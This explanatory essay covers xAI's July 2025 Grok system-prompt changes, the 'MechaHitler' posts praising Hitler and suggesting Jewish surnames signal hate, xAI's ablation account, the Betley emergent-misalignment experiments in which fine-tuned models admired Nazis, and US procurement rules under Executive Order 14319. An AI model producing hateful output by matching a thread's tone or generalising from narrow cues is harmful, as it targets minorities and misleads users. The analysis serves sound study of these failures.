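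## 2025 and 2026: Grok's rewritten instructions and US rules against 'woke' AI

Developers designed most earlier fixes to stop AI systems from insulting minorities or leaving them out. By 2025 Elon Musk and the Trump administration were trying to reverse what they saw as overcorrection. Musk's company xAI rewrote the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, to make it less politically cautious, and in July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler. Two weeks later President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and politically neutral. In October 2026 officials were still working out how to write those requirements into contracts.

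### What xAI changed

Grok replies to posts on Musk's social network X when a user types "@grok". In June 2025 it wrote that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Multiple studies support this, according to The Decoder. But after a user complained, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and the company updated Grok's system prompt over that holiday weekend, according to PBS.

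Outsiders could read the new lines because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts about two months earlier, after the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide". Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* quotes two of the new lines, which told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

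On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon and apologised on 12 July for the "horrific behavior".

The company blamed a different set of instructions. It said an update to the software that feeds posts to Grok had accidentally restored outdated text at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The text was active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to find the cause of a fault, and identified three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They were instructions to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who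 are politically correct"; to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response; and to reply "just like a human" without repeating what the post already contained.

xAI deleted the outdated instructions and the code that had added them. It also removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the published prompt for Grok 3. But the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI launched days after the incident, allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, as The Decoder reports.

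### How tolerance for offence could become racism

The first line describes how readers might react, not what Grok may claim. It therefore does not distinguish an unwelcome truth from a racist lie, since both can offend politically correct people. The other two lines have a similar gap. The table pairs each one with invented posts.

| Instruction | Post where it works as intended | Post where it could produce racism |
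|---|---|---|
| Don't be afraid to offend | "Is this popular charity wasting its money?" | "Which ethnic group is to blame for this?" |
| Match the tone of the post | A joke about a football team | A joke about Jews |
| Reply like a human and don't repeat the post | A match result, to which Grok adds a comment | A racist claim, to which Grok adds another |

A person given these instructions would probably still refuse to praise Hitler, because they would assume that their employer wanted bluntness rather than bigotry. Grok did not reliably interpret the instructions that way. The wording may have acted as a cue, because language models learn which kinds of sentences go together, and people who announce that they aren't afraid to offend the politically correct may often follow with a stereotype. Alternatively, post-training may have taught Grok to avoid racism mainly because it offends people,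 in which case an instruction to disregard offence would remove much of the protection. xAI published nothing that supports either explanation.

xAI found that the second line led Grok to prioritize matching earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. Each reply then became part of the thread, so Grok's tone could become more extreme over several exchanges. Users had also steered Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist posts in 2016, partly through a function that repeated whatever they dictated.

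The published prompt allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated. But Grok had to judge the evidence itself, and the prompt's instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased could have led it to discount reports that contradicted a racist claim.

### What xAI's explanation leaves untested

xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose xAI runs 1,000 posts through four versions of the prompt. Grok gives no hateful replies without the offence and tone lines, 2 with only the offence line, 3 with only the tone line and 60 with both. Removing either line nearly eliminates the problem, so an ablation would identify both as culprits, although neither does much harm alone.

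xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", meaning that the update had changed only the surrounding software. The model may still have contributed, because another company's model might not have praised Hitler when given the same text. A simple test would be to give the outdated instructions to several models and compare their replies.

Musk's own explanations varied. In a livestream, he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PC Gamer. Maginative reports that on 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the underlying language model. This suggests that the instructions were not the only cause.

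Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, suspects that a poorly phrased prompt and changes to the training data both contributed. He adds that Grok may have been imitating Musk. Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about immigration and other contentious subjects, but it was a later model, so this is weak evidence of what caused the 8 July posts. The Decoder notes that xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods.

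xAI's account also leaves out the lines it had published over the weekend. They appear to have been active for about a day before the outdated text returned. If that text was the only cause, Grok's replies during that day should have contained no praise of Hitler. A count of hateful replies before and after 11 p.m. on 7 July would test this, but xAI did not release one.

Outsiders also could not have spotted the outdated text in advance. Willison found that the line about not being afraid to offend does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. The line may be older than that history, but publishing a system prompt helps outsiders only if it includes everything the model receives.

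The New York Times tested Grok's published prompts by asking it 41 political questions using versions from different dates. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt, but made a definite claim under the July prompt. This is good evidence that a few lines can change Grok's political answers, but it does not show that those lines could produce praise of Hitler.

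The incident also affected the next model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" posts (Willison, 2025). The existing instructions had not covered this case either, so xAI added a line requiring Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on what earlier versions had said.

### A controlled parallel: emergent misalignment

A narrow change can also cause broad bad behaviour in controlled experiments, which Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. Some models they fine-tuned on code with security holes expressed admiration for Nazis, although the code had nothing to do with race or politics.

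This is stronger evidence than xAI's account because it includes a control. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the same effect, so extra training on code was not enough to cause it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model, which suggests that the same examples can affect models to different degrees.

In both cases the models may have generalized from a narrow cue to a broader character. A programmer who hands over unsafe code without warning may not care about harming people, and someone who boasts of offending the politically correct may hold racist views. This hypothesis would explain why insecure code presented as teaching material did not have the same effect, since teaching students about a security hole does not suggest malice.

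Fine-tuning a model on examples alters its weights, so the behaviour can appear in any product that uses the model, whatever its system prompt contains. Changing an instruction in the system prompt affects only the products that include that instruction. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change an AI's behaviour quickly without a full update.

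An instruction is also easier to inspect and undo than a change made through training. xAI's engineers could read the three lines and delete them. The training examples used by Betley's team contained only code, so there was no sentence about Nazis to remove. To reverse such a change, a developer has to retrain the model or return to an earlier copy, then test it on subjects unrelated to the original examples. Musk hoped that a new foundation model would solve Grok's problem, and if it worked, that would be a representational fix.

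### The executive order of July 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives three examples of what the administration wanted to prevent:

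- When users requested pictures of Vikings, popes or the Founding Fathers, a "major AI model" drew people of the wrong race or sex.
- Another model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races.
- A third asserted that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order's first two examples match complaints about Google's Gemini in February 2024, although the order names no product. It attributes the altered historical figures to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Google had described the historical errors as unintended.

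The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

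Under that last exception, a vendor can satisfy this part of the rule by disclosing its system prompt, evaluations or other documents. The order applies only to government purchases. If a vendor breaks the contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

### From principles to contracts

On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It required agencies to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report biased output. For some uses, agencies may also request system prompts, content filter details and bias test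 results. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the guidance does not prohibit any particular model. The guidance also affects image generators less than language models, even though the order's first example concerned images. Agencies buying image tools need only use it to inform their document requests, and only "where practicable".

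Agencies then wrote contract terms that differed considerably. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause named DEI as a dogma, which Vought's guidance had not done. It also banned intentional ideological judgements but left out the order's exception for judgements that users request or can see.

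In a contract clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the Department of Energy tried to define neutrality through a model's default behaviour. The model must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective. Contractors must test for political and demographic bias and must correct, at their own expense, any systematic bias the government finds.

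One of the tests uses a prompt pair, two requests that differ only in the group or political side they name. In a hypothetical test, a contractor asks a model for 100 speeches supporting one party and 100 supporting the other. If the model refuses 4 requests from the first set and 30 from the second, it is treating the parties differently.

GSA moved in the other direction: its June draft still required the "unbiased AI principles", but the final clause of 28 September mostly dropped the term. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause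 took effect on 19 October.

That same month the Pentagon adopted both original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported on its memo to acquisition leaders on 23 October. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors will have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about output that appears to violate the principles. Pentagon officials can adapt the model contract language to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

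### Can officials define neutrality more exactly than diversity?

The administration defends the order mainly on grounds of accuracy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as protection from output that ideologies such as DEI have biased "at the cost of accuracy". For historical pictures, accuracy is a more exact standard than an instruction to vary people, because a tester can compare an image of the Founding Fathers with the historical record. A rule that prioritises historical accuracy also provides an exception to such an instruction, which Gemini either lacked or failed to apply.

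The Energy Department's clause is also more specific than the diversity instructions that users extracted from ChatGPT. It distinguishes default answers from answers for users who want a particular view, and it provides for testing and repairs. Supporters can add that the order directs officials to avoid excessive detail and let vendors choose their own methods.

Critics doubt that contracts can define ideological neutrality. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed GSA's changes and told FedScoop that they reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected to the phrase "unsolicited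 ideological content", which she said could mean very different things to different people.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, worried that an official could use even the requirement for objectivity to put political pressure on a vendor, but he thought the final clause left less room for this than earlier drafts had. Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

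The critics have the stronger argument on neutrality, because neutrality can conflict with truth-seeking. Paired prompts about two candidates who each claim to have won an election should produce different answers, since only one of them won. The Energy Department's clause forbids disadvantaging any "viewpoint", which read literally would include Holocaust denial. The clause also requires factual answers, which should prevent that reading, but it does not specify which principle takes priority.

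Grok's answer about political violence shows how the two principles can conflict. Research supported its claim that right-wing violence was deadlier, so an official could defend the claim as truth-seeking, but Musk treated it as evidence of bias. A model that declined to answer would look neutral but might withhold the best available evidence.

The order is no easier to apply to pictures of the present. Its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs." DALL-E 3 tended to draw white people, and an official could describe any deliberate correction of this tendency as manipulation, but the uncorrected pictures did not show the population accurately.

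Stating the right principles does not guarantee that a model will follow them. The outdated instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts also told it to stick to its core beliefs of "truth-seeking and neutrality", almost the same two principles that Trump's order adopted two weeks later. But the federal rules also require documents and, in some contracts, tests, so agencies don't have to rely only on a prompt's wording.

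### A direction without a stopping point

An instruction to show more kinds of people, or to worry less about offence, pushes a model away from its current behaviour without specifying how far to go. The developer may have a limit in mind, such as historical accuracy or ordinary decency, but the model has to infer it from whatever else it has learned.

On 12 July 2025, Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both the left-wing answers he disliked and "mechahitler". Stronger wording in Grok's instructions might correct more of the left-wing answers but produce more of the "mechahitler" kind. What counts as neutral depends on which disputes are judged to have two reasonable sides, and the federal principles leave most of that judgment to the model and its vendor.
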